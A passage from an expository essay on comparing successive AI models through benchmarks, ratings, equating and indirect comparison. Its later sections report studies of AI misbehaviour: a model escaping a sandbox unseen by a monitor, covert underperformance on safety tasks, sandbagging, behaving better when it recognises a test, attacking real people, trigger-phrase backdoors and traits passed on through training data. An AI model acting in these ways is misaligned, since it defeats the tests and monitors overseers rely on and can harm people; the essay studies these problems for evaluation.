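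A developer who runs many tests and publishes only some of the results can make a new model look equal to its predecessor without falsifying any score. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that companies can publish only the benchmarks on which their models do well. A test that is too insensitive to detect a difference can also make two models look equal, as the Connectors result shows.

Dropping a few items can make two models look equivalent. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B 77% on the same 1,000 items, with 75 items that only A got right and 45 that only B got right. If the developer looks through B's failures and discards 30 of the 75 as badly worded, both models get 770 of the remaining 970 items right, or 79.4%. Even if those 30 items are badly worded, the comparison is biased because the developer looked for faults only in items B got wrong. Reviewers should therefore check items without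 knowing which model got them right.

In March, OpenAI decided to drop two tests of how well a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's written reasoning. GPT-5.4 had done substantially worse on them than GPT-5 Thinking. After reading samples, OpenAI attributed much of the decline to mismatches between the monitor and the grader. It published the decline, its reasons and its plans to repair the tests, so readers can judge the decision, but they can't tell whether OpenAI would have found the same faults if GPT-5.4 had done better. Running both models on the repaired tests would show whether the decline was real.

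A developer can also change the model between tests. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If such results are used to link A to C through B, the B compared with A is a different model from the B compared with C.

It isn't clear how common selective reporting is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared nine benchmarks that developers were thought to optimise for with ten others. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimised for particular benchmarks or reported scores strategically. Because the comparison covered only 19 benchmarks, this null result is weak evidence that selective reporting is rare.

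### Preregistration and a common core

Preregistration means recording the tests, scoring rules and margin before seeing any results. A developer can still change the plan, but outsiders can see what changed and when. Gringras found that the original sycophancy questions didn't test sycophancy, added a new set in a dated addendum and kept the old questions as a control. Zhang and Yang logged 17 amendments to their plans. In one exploratory analysis, giving judges a list of a proposal's known defects seemed to narrow the gap between versions, but a preregistered repeat on another family of judges didn't confirm it.

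Each comparison in a chain could follow its own preregistered plan and still use a different suite, so the developer also needs a common core, a set of items that stays in every suite with the same prompts, tools and scoring rules. Score differences on the core then add up as they would on a fixed suite, and anyone with the saved results can compare the first model directly with the last.

The core should include items that current models mostly fail, or later models will soon saturate it. The developer should also keep the items private so that later models don't learn the answers in training. Even a saturated core can reveal a serious loss. For example, Connectors can no longer separate the best models, but it would still show if a new model fell back to GPT-5.1's score of 64.9%.

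A core set of test items can't cover abilities and risks that nobody had thought of when the lineage began. Those need new items, and older models will have no scores on them unless the developer runs those models before retiring them. Running only the latest model on both the old and new suites would still leave the first model without a score on the new suite.

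## Ratings that place every model on one scale

Statistical methods can compare models that never answered the same items by rating every model on one numerical scale. Equality of these ratings is always transitive, as it is for any label that a tester gives each model separately. This transitivity comes from the method and isn't evidence about the models, because ratings can be fitted even to results that contradict one another. Testers can get evidence about the models by checking how well the results fit a single scale.

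### Ratings from head-to-head contests

On many leaderboards, a person or an AI judge sees two models' replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns the results of such contests into ratings. Each model has a strength β, and

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded results most likely. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, express the same strengths on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

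Under this formula, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. If A ties B and B ties C, both odds are 1 to 1, so A should tie C.

Real results can differ from this prediction. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison in which an AI judge rated GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o as tied and preferred GPT-4o to Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

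Even when the rating formula fits perfectly, only exact ties are transitive. If each model in a lineage beats its predecessor 52% of the time, each neighboring pair looks tied, but the model ten steps after the first beats it 69% of the time.

### Ties that don't chain under a consistent judge

A contest can break the chain even if the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose three models answer two prompts, and their answers have these qualities:

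| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The judge always picks the better answer. Models A and C each beat B on the first prompt and lose to it on the second, so each ties with B overall. But A beats C on both prompts.

On each prompt, the judge's preferences are transitive. The intransitivity comes from counting wins, which ignores their size. B beats C by 4 on the second prompt and loses by 1 on the first, but each result counts as one win. Comparing average quality would restore transitivity, with A and B equal at 4 and C lower at 2.5, but would require a judge that can score answers on a scale that means the same thing on every prompt.

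A Bradley–Terry fit to these six contests ranks A first, B second and C third. It predicts that A beats B 68% of the time, B beats C 68% of the time and A beats C 82% of the time, but the actual rates were 50%, 50% and 100%.

The choice of reference model also changes the result. With B as the reference, A and C look equal because each wins half its contests against B. With C as the reference, A looks better than B because A wins every contest against C and B wins only half. A fixed reference limits how far apart the test scores of two accepted models can be, but not how often one beats the other.

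Even a consistent judge can produce a cycle with three prompts. Suppose the judge ranks the models A, B, C on the first prompt, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. A then beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. This pattern is called the Condorcet paradox in voting theory. Bradley–Terry gives all three models the same rating, although no two of them tied.

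### Judges that contradict themselves

AI judges add their own inconsistencies. Xu and colleagues studied these inconsistencies with AlpacaEval, a varied set of instructions whose leaderboard ranks models by their win rate against one reference model. They compared 20 models, using GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. They showed each judge every pair of replies twice in each order and averaged the results.

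The main measure was the share of instructions on which a judge's preferences among three models violated transitivity. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this share was 4.0% for three models far apart in quality and 8.5% for three similar ones. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was between 21% and 23% however far apart the models were. The stronger judge was therefore less consistent on similar models, the ones people are most likely to call equal.

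Part of the cause was position bias, a tendency to favour a reply because it comes first or second. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of instructions when the replies swapped places. But GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were sometimes non-transitive even on instructions where the order made no difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but made non-transitive preferences more common, and allowing it to declare ties increased both.

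Averaged over all instructions, the stronger judge's preferences contained no cycles among the 20 models, but the rankings still depended on which model served as the reference. When each model served as the reference in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in every list. Keeping the same rank is a strict standard, because models with similar scores easily change places. Some of the instability may also come from counting wins, as in the two-prompt example, rather than from errors by the judge.

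Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. They compared the resulting ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. When adjusted for reply length, the usual AlpacaEval method gave a Kendall's tau of 82.1%, and the round-robin gave 86.3%. For 20 models, this means that 13 of the 190 pairs were in the opposite order to Chatbot Arena's with the round-robin, compared with 17 with the usual method.

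This modest improvement requires comparing the twentieth model on a leaderboard with 19 others instead of one. Xu and colleagues also tried a tournament that matches a new model with others of similar strength. It needs only about five comparisons for a list of that size and gave nearly the same rankings. A round-robin makes the ratings depend less on any one opponent, but they can still misstate how two particular models compare, as the two-prompt example shows.

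*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher rates of non-transitivity. For each question, Yu and colleagues compared seven models' responses in pairs and counted a response as non-transitive if it belonged to a loop of preferences. With Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, 68% of responses were non-transitive. This figure isn't comparable with the 4% to 8.5% for GPT-4-Turbo, partly because one loop can include all seven responses to a question. They also count loops that contain ties, such as "A ties B, B ties C, A beats C". A judge that can't detect small differences, like Luce's coffee drinker, would produce many such loops even if its judgments were consistent.

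Yu and colleagues then trained a smaller judge on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts. They ordered the responses in each loop by their number of wins and discarded the verdicts that conflicted with this order, about 20% of the total. The smaller judge's rate of non-transitivity was 50.5% when trained on the remaining verdicts, compared with 64.3% when trained on all of them. Discarding a random 20% instead had little effect.

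The judge's agreement with human raters improved much less, from 66.5% to 67.1%. A judge can be perfectly transitive without being accurate, for example by always preferring the longer reply. In the version published in 2026, Yu and colleagues report that human raters agreed with each other on 34.4% of the discarded comparisons and 52.6% of the others. People therefore probably couldn't reliably rank the replies in many of the discarded comparisons either.

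### Joining benchmarks through shared models

Item response theory places test results on a scale in much the same way as Bradley–Terry does for contests. It comes from educational testing, where it allows examiners to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how that research organisation applies it to AI models. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

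expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes as capability moves away from that point.

A model that took more than one benchmark links those benchmarks. Suppose A and B took benchmark S, B and C took benchmark T, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. B scores 50% on S, so the difficulty of S equals B's capability. A scores 73% on S, which puts A one unit above B. B scores 27% on T, so T is one unit harder than S. C scores 50% on T, which puts C one unit above B too. A and C therefore get the same rating, although they took no benchmark in common.

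The calculation assumes that B's scores on S and T reflect the same capability. Suppose B's developer had trained it on questions like those in S, and it would otherwise have scored 27% on S. S would then be one unit harder than it seemed, and A would be one unit better than C. B's inflated score would make A and C look equal even though their own scores were accurate.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces the influence of any one score by using many shared models. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks and includes a model only if at least four of its scores, adjusted to a common range, are between 10% and 90%. The version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

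Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model gets an estimate and a 90% interval for its position relative to those two. Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equivalent, so a tester would still have to declare an equivalence margin.

A margin in ECI points is hard to interpret because it corresponds to different score gaps on different benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's rating rises from 145 to 150, its expected score goes from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

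A model's rating can also change even if the model stays the same, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. *The Epoch Brief* for 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists them at 169 and 166. As with OpenAI's system cards, anyone comparing a new model with an old one should therefore take both ratings from the same version of the index.

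### What a tie on the index hides

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on the ECI, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The commentator Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra matches Fable on the index. If one number fully described each model, the two should get about the same score on every test.

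Astra and Fable tie on the ECI, but Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 9.3% on the alignment tasks in GDPx, a benchmark of professional and technical work from the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis attributes much of Astra's gain to healthcare and insurance tasks, in which it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Zvi doubts that such metrics capture alignment and considers Astra fairly misaligned. Still, the tie on the ECI didn't mean that the two models would handle personal data equally well on these tasks.

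OpenAI's own figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. The comparison is inexact because Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. Zvi's *AI #195* notes that Fable was three points ahead on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Fable was running at its maximum setting, and at the next setting down the two models were level.

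The models they replaced show more clearly how strengths can offset each other. GPT-6 Astra was 2 points above Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI in Lee's figures, but 3 points below it on a software engineering version of the index. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra led by 10 points on AutomationBench, a test of automating office work, and Fable led by 7.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge.

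When two models have different strengths, the choice of tests determines whether they tie. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* followed GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 through three versions of the Artificial Analysis index, while the models themselves stayed the same. Fable led by 66 to 61 in the first version. Four days later, after Artificial Analysis had added some tests and removed a saturated one, Fable led by 57 to 55. Three days after that, with two more tests in the index, both models scored 53.

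*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that a single number can't cleanly capture a model's capabilities. Its formula explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

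*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four. Equality on all four axes is still transitive, but fewer pairs of models will be equal, and many pairs will have no overall winner because each model leads on some axes. An assessor interested in one risk may learn more from the axis most relevant to it than from any overall rating.

### When two tests are interchangeable

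Educational testers face the same problem whenever they replace an exam paper. Equating means converting scores so that it doesn't matter which version a student took. Experts usually list five conditions for equating, and most pairs of AI suites fail some of them.

| Condition | Requirement | Typical position of AI suites |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same ability or tendency | Two versions of one suite may meet this; different benchmarks usually don't |
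| Equal reliability | Both tests measure it with the same precision | Often fails, because suites differ in length and in how close models are to the maximum |
| Symmetry | Converting a score from S to T and back returns the original score | Depends on the method of conversion |
| Equity | A test-taker has no reason to prefer either test | Often fails, because developers can choose tests that suit their models |
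| Population invariance | The same conversion works for every group of test-takers | Doubtful across developers |

The most obvious method, predicting scores on one test from scores on the other, violates symmetry. If scores on S and T have a correlation of 0.8, a model 2 standard deviations above average on S is predicted to score 1.6 standard deviations above average on T. Predicting its S score from that T score gives 1.28 instead of the original 2. An item-response curve avoids this because it links each score to one capability level in both directions.

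Equity fails when tests differ in precision, even if they are equally difficult. Suppose the pass mark is 75% and a model would get 70% right in the long run. It has about a 16% chance of passing a test with 100 items, but less than a 0.1% chance with 1,000. A developer should therefore prefer the short test if their model's long-run score is below the pass mark, and the long test if it is above. The psychometrician Frederic Lord showed that strict equity is possible only if both tests are free of measurement error or already interchangeable, so in practice testers aim for an approximation.

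Testers can check population invariance by calculating the conversion separately for each group of models and comparing the results. A conversion between SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench based on Claude models would probably underestimate a Gemini model's GeoBench score. The same check within a lineage would show whether a conversion based on older models still works for newer ones. This is related to measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in each model.

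When two tests don't meet these conditions, testers can still publish a concordance, a table of roughly corresponding scores. American universities use one for the SAT and the ACT, two admissions exams with different content. The table helps them compare groups of applicants, but it doesn't show that a particular student would have got the corresponding score on the other exam. An index that combines tests of coding, maths and images allows a similarly loose comparison of models.

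Unlike a student, who gets tired over two long exams and may remember questions, a model whose weights don't change can take both the old and new suites from a fresh start. If old models are still available, developers can run several of them on both suites and check the conversion directly.

### Indirect comparison in medicine

Medical researchers often need to compare two drugs that nobody has tested against each other. If one trial compared A with B and another compared B with C, the trials link A and C through B. Bucher's method, published in 1997 and named after the epidemiologist Heiner Bucher, adds the estimated differences and, if the trials are independent, their variances:

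difference(A, C) = difference(A, B) + difference(B, C)

variance(A, C) = variance(A, B) + variance(B, C)

The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows with the square root of the number of links if all links are equally precise. Network meta-analysis extends the method to many treatments and combines direct and indirect evidence.

Suppose testers compare models A and B on a random sample of 1,000 items and find a gap of 3.0 points, with a standard error of 1.09. They compare B and C on a separate sample from the same population and get the same figures. The estimated gap between A and C is then 6.0 points, with a standard error of 1.54 and a 95% interval of about 3 to 9 points.

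Adding estimates requires far fewer test items than adding margins. To show that the first and last models in a five-link chain are within 2 points of each other, assuming equal models and 12% churn, a developer needs about 64,200 items per link when dividing the margin among the links, but about 12,850 when adding the five estimates and testing the total. The total has five times the variance of one link, so each link needs five times as many items as a single comparison, while dividing the margin by five requires 25 times as many.

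The variances add only if the errors are independent. If all the models answered the same items and the tester used the same saved results for B in both comparisons, B's score cancels out of the sum, leaving the direct comparison of A and C, which has its own standard error. Errors in the same direction are more dangerous. If a judge favours each new model over its predecessor by 1 point, five links add up to a bias of 5 points, which the standard error does not include.

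Network meta-analysts also make what they call the transitivity assumption, which differs from transitivity as a property of a relation. They assume that the trials are alike in everything that affects the difference between treatments, such as the patients' age or the severity of their illness, so the A–B difference would have been about the same among the patients in the B–C trial. For AI models, the corresponding factors include the mix of items, the scaffold and the version of the judge.

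Violating this assumption can hide a large difference. Suppose model A scores 10 points higher than B on maths and the same on law, while B scores the same as C on maths and 10 points higher on law. A tester who compares A with B on law and B with C on maths finds no difference in either comparison. The indirect estimate of the difference between A and C is therefore zero, however many items the tester uses, but A is 10 points better than C in both subjects. Reporting results by subject would reveal the mistake, because the two comparisons would have no subject in common.

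Percentage points can mislead even when the subjects match, because gaps shrink near the top of the scale. Suppose A beats B by 53% to 50% on a hard suite, and B beats C by 97% to 94% on an easy one. Adding the gaps puts A 6 points ahead of C. Bradley–Terry and item response theory use log-odds instead. If B's log-odds lead over C is the same on the hard suite as on the easy one, C would score about 33% on the hard suite, 20 points below A. Medical researchers often add log odds ratios for the same reason, but the result here still depends on B's log-odds lead over C being the same on both suites.

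When direct evidence exists, researchers compare it with the indirect estimate, and a discrepancy suggests that the chained comparisons aren't alike. OpenAI's unadjusted HealthBench scores would fail this check, since chaining the March and July cards gave a much smaller gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol than the July card alone. If both estimates have wide intervals, researchers can miss a substantial discrepancy, so agreement is weaker evidence that the comparisons are alike.

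## Whether a test measures the same thing in successive models

Margins, ratings and indirect comparisons depend on measurement invariance, which means that a score of 70% indicates the same ability in the newest model as in the oldest. This condition can fail even when the items, prompts and scoring rules stay the same. Two models linked by a chain of equal scores can then differ widely in what the suite was supposed to measure.

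### Equal scores from unequal models

Let θ be the underlying trait, such as skill at maths or a tendency to deceive users, X the score, and M the model that takes the test. Measurement invariance holds if, for every score x, every level of θ and every model m,

P(X = x | θ, M = m) = P(X = x | θ)

If a test measures the same trait in successive models, two models with the same level of that trait have the same chance of getting any particular score. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI models psychological tests designed for people, points out that comparisons between populations are valid only if this condition holds.

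Suppose models B and C saw some of a suite's items in training but model A did not. Each model gets every memorised item right and does as well on the rest as it would on new questions.

| Model | Success rate on new questions | Share of items memorised | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 25% | 70% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 70% |

"Same total score" is transitive, so A and C do have equal scores. But ability fell by 10 points at each link.

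Educational testers look for such failures by matching test-takers with similar total scores and checking whether one group does unexpectedly well on a particular item. This could expose B, which gets one quarter of the items right every time and the others right only 60% of the time. It would not detect the effect of training B on similar questions if that training raised its chances equally on every item. In the item-response formula, making every item one unit easier for B has the same effect as making B one unit more capable, so no analysis of those scores can distinguish the two.

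Models with equal totals on a single suite can also have different mixtures of abilities, as models tied on the ECI can. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, fitted an item-response model to the answers of 1,000 open-weight models on the whole of MMLU. Ability in science and maths subjects correlated with ability in the other subjects at 0.965, which is high but reliably below 1. About 22% of the 50 models that ranked highest on the science and maths questions were still missing from the top 50 by total score.

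Personality tests are far from invariant across language models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gave a 44-item questionnaire to models that were imitating particular people. In eight of its pairwise comparisons between models, 15 to 22 items differed significantly in how strongly answers tracked the trait the item was meant to measure. Those models came from different developers, and successive versions of one model may be more alike.

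### Training on the test

Contamination, the presence of test material in training data, tends to favour later models. If a suite appears online after A's training ends but before C's begins, only C can have learned the answers. Keeping a public suite fixed makes it easier to chain comparisons between models, but each new model may have been trained on it.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect with about 1,200 new problems written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. The inflation therefore varied between models, so a single correction for all of them would not have restored invariance.

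A developer can run the same check within a lineage by writing a new set of items for each release and giving both models the old and new sets. In the example above, A would score 70% on each set, while B would fall to 60% on the new one.

### Refusals and weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools or further training. If testers elicit a new model's abilities less fully than its predecessor's, a dangerous improvement can look like no change.

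The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox (an isolated environment) without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. The figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the runs in which it made an attempt, compared with under 15% for earlier models. But it refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused as often in this sandbox, it succeeded in about 16% of its runs there. An assessor who counted refusals as failures could then rate it equal to an older model that never refused and succeeded 15% of the time. A jailbreak that stopped the refusals would reveal the difference.

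GPT-6 Astra is a less visible case. OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI did not find the effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, so a suite of safety research tasks would understate the gain in ability from Sol to Astra. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and that Astra may have found the tasks dubious but not wanted to refuse openly.

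Further training can recover hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore full performance without the password. Weaker demonstrations worked less reliably, which is a problem for testers measuring abilities beyond those of any available expert.

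Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a brief search for it in tests of dangerous capabilities. The search generally found no sign of sandbagging that would have changed the results. In the clearest case, a version of the model without harmlessness training considered giving a superficial answer but then tried harder.

### Recognising a test

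Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose model A never recognises a test and misbehaves in 2% of cases, both in tests and in real use. Model C recognises 90% of test cases and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 20% of the other test cases and in 20% of real cases. Both models misbehave in 2% of test cases, but C misbehaves ten times as often as A in real use.

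OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that awareness of being tested is likely to change across successive models because more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and contrived obstacles. An environment that seemed realistic to one generation may therefore look artificial to the next. According to the OpenAI system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra but performed about the same on most alignment tests. If awareness improves behaviour in those tests, equal scores could hide a decline in alignment.

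Reported rates of evaluation awareness in Anthropic's models vary widely with the definition of awareness. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion of a test in about 6% of transcripts from its automated audit, a substantial increase on earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, as the share of transcripts in which Anthropic's readings of the model's internal state linked awareness to a concrete choice. AISI's figure for Mythos 5.2, as reported by 凤凰网, is 96%, but it includes every run in which the model considered whether it was in an evaluation, whatever it concluded. The 6%, 43% and 96% figures can't show which model is more aware because they measure different things, but the increase from 35% to 43% compares two versions on the same measure.

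Anthropic describes the effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour as "modest". If awareness mattered only in the 6% of transcripts where Sonnet 5 mentioned it, removing it could change a simple pass rate by at most 6 percentage points. That would still be a large change for a behaviour that occurs in 1% of cases, and the limit doesn't cover awareness the model doesn't mention. Cheema objects that the system card for Mythos 5.2 doesn't give the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

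OpenAI has more direct evidence from *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar real situations. The test measured whether agents respect warnings, and the real cases came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six models did worse in the test. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose of the test substantially raised or lowered its success rate.

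Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that models in the study succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded in 22.8%. The gap between test and real use ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 points, depending on the model.

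These tests understated how often models succeed in real use, but by very different amounts. The smallest gap was 10 percentage points and the largest was 37. If two models with those gaps both succeeded in 46% of test cases, they would succeed in 56% and 83% of real ones. OpenAI notes that models with higher test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test still helped to rank them. The evidence covers six models and one type of test, and Hsu and Arnesen could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

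Newer models may also react differently to being told that a task is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat and added one line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53%, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. The measured improvement between the two versions was therefore 23 points without the line and 46 points with it. This was a tentative experiment, run in a couple of days on a single environment.

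A mistaken belief that a situation is a test can also make behaviour worse. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators count misbehaviour as evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An assessor who excuses a new model's failures because its reasoning mentions a simulation, but counts its predecessor's, would bias the comparison towards the new model.

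### What common descent adds

A developer may have a reason besides the scores to think two models are alike. A compressed or fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, and the developer usually changes them only slightly, so most of what the parent learned should survive, including its behaviour on inputs that nobody tested. Equal scores are also more likely to mean the same thing if both models produce their answers in the same way.

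This argument applies only to models that inherit weights. A successor trained from scratch may share its predecessor's name and some of its data, and outsiders often can't tell from a release whether the weights were inherited. Even if they were inherited, a small amount of further training can change behaviour a great deal.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, fine-tuned two chat models and tested them on 330 harmful requests. After training on ten harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2-7b-Chat's from 0.3% to 16.1%. High learning rates and small batches worsened the damage, and mixing in safety examples reduced it without eliminating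 it. A developer who fine-tunes a model for customer service therefore can't assume that it refuses harmful requests as reliably as the original model.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects far from its training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The resulting model sometimes praised the enslavement of humans by AI or gave dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a wider set chosen in advance. The original GPT-4o gave none on the eight questions.

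The effect depended on the context of the code. When the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same code did not produce misalignment. In another version, the insecure code appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. On a suite that didn't include the phrase, the model would have appeared practically equal to its parent.

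Models can also pass on traits through their output. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything but numbers and trained a student on 10,000 of the sequences. The student, built on the same underlying model as the teacher, named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Number sequences from a misaligned teacher led a student to give misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

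This transfer generally vanished when the teacher and student came from different base models. It also failed when the student only read the sequences in its prompt instead of training on them. Cloud and colleagues proved that, if the two models start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever that output is about. Starting from the same base model therefore makes models more alike outside the tests, but the resemblance includes faults that neither the tests nor the training data reveal. A developer who uses an old model to write training data for its successor may therefore pass on a fault that the old model's evaluation missed.

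A derived model can also react to oversight differently from its parent. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten models had to choose between following a rule and expressing a value such as sympathy. Their compliance differed by about 5 to 50 points between prompts that suggested monitoring and prompts that ruled it out. The gap was largest for DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on output from its R1 model. The parent was among the other nine models, so the derived model was more sensitive to monitoring than its parent.

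Closely related releases from one developer can differ similarly. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the problem.

### Comparing models from the inside

Researchers can look for changes that scores miss by comparing the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations on unrelated text before and after fine-tuning. The differences on the first few words were enough to indicate the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers amplified those differences, the models wrote text resembling the fine-tuning data. The traces were much weaker when the fine-tuning data also included ordinary text, so the method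 may work less well on releases that combine many kinds of training.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI compared models before and after the kind of training Betley and colleagues used. They found an internal feature associated with toxic characters that became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Retraining on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored good behaviour.

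Researchers can test whether awareness of a test improves a model's score by suppressing related features inside the model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic identified features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become more prominent during alignment training. Suppressing one associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. Some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in tests may therefore have depended on recognising them. But the suppression could also have removed a general wariness that is useful outside tests, so the size of the change doesn't directly measure the effect of awareness.

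Measurements of a model's internals must also measure the same thing in each model being compared. Anthropic compared Sonnet 5 with Mythos 5 using probes, which look for patterns of activation linked to testing, and by asking each model how likely it was that a transcript came from a test. Sonnet 5 appeared about as aware of being tested as Mythos 5 on the probes, but less aware on the models' own ratings. Anthropic warns that probes may pick up unrelated concepts, and that a model asked for a rating may reach a conclusion it hadn't considered during the original task.

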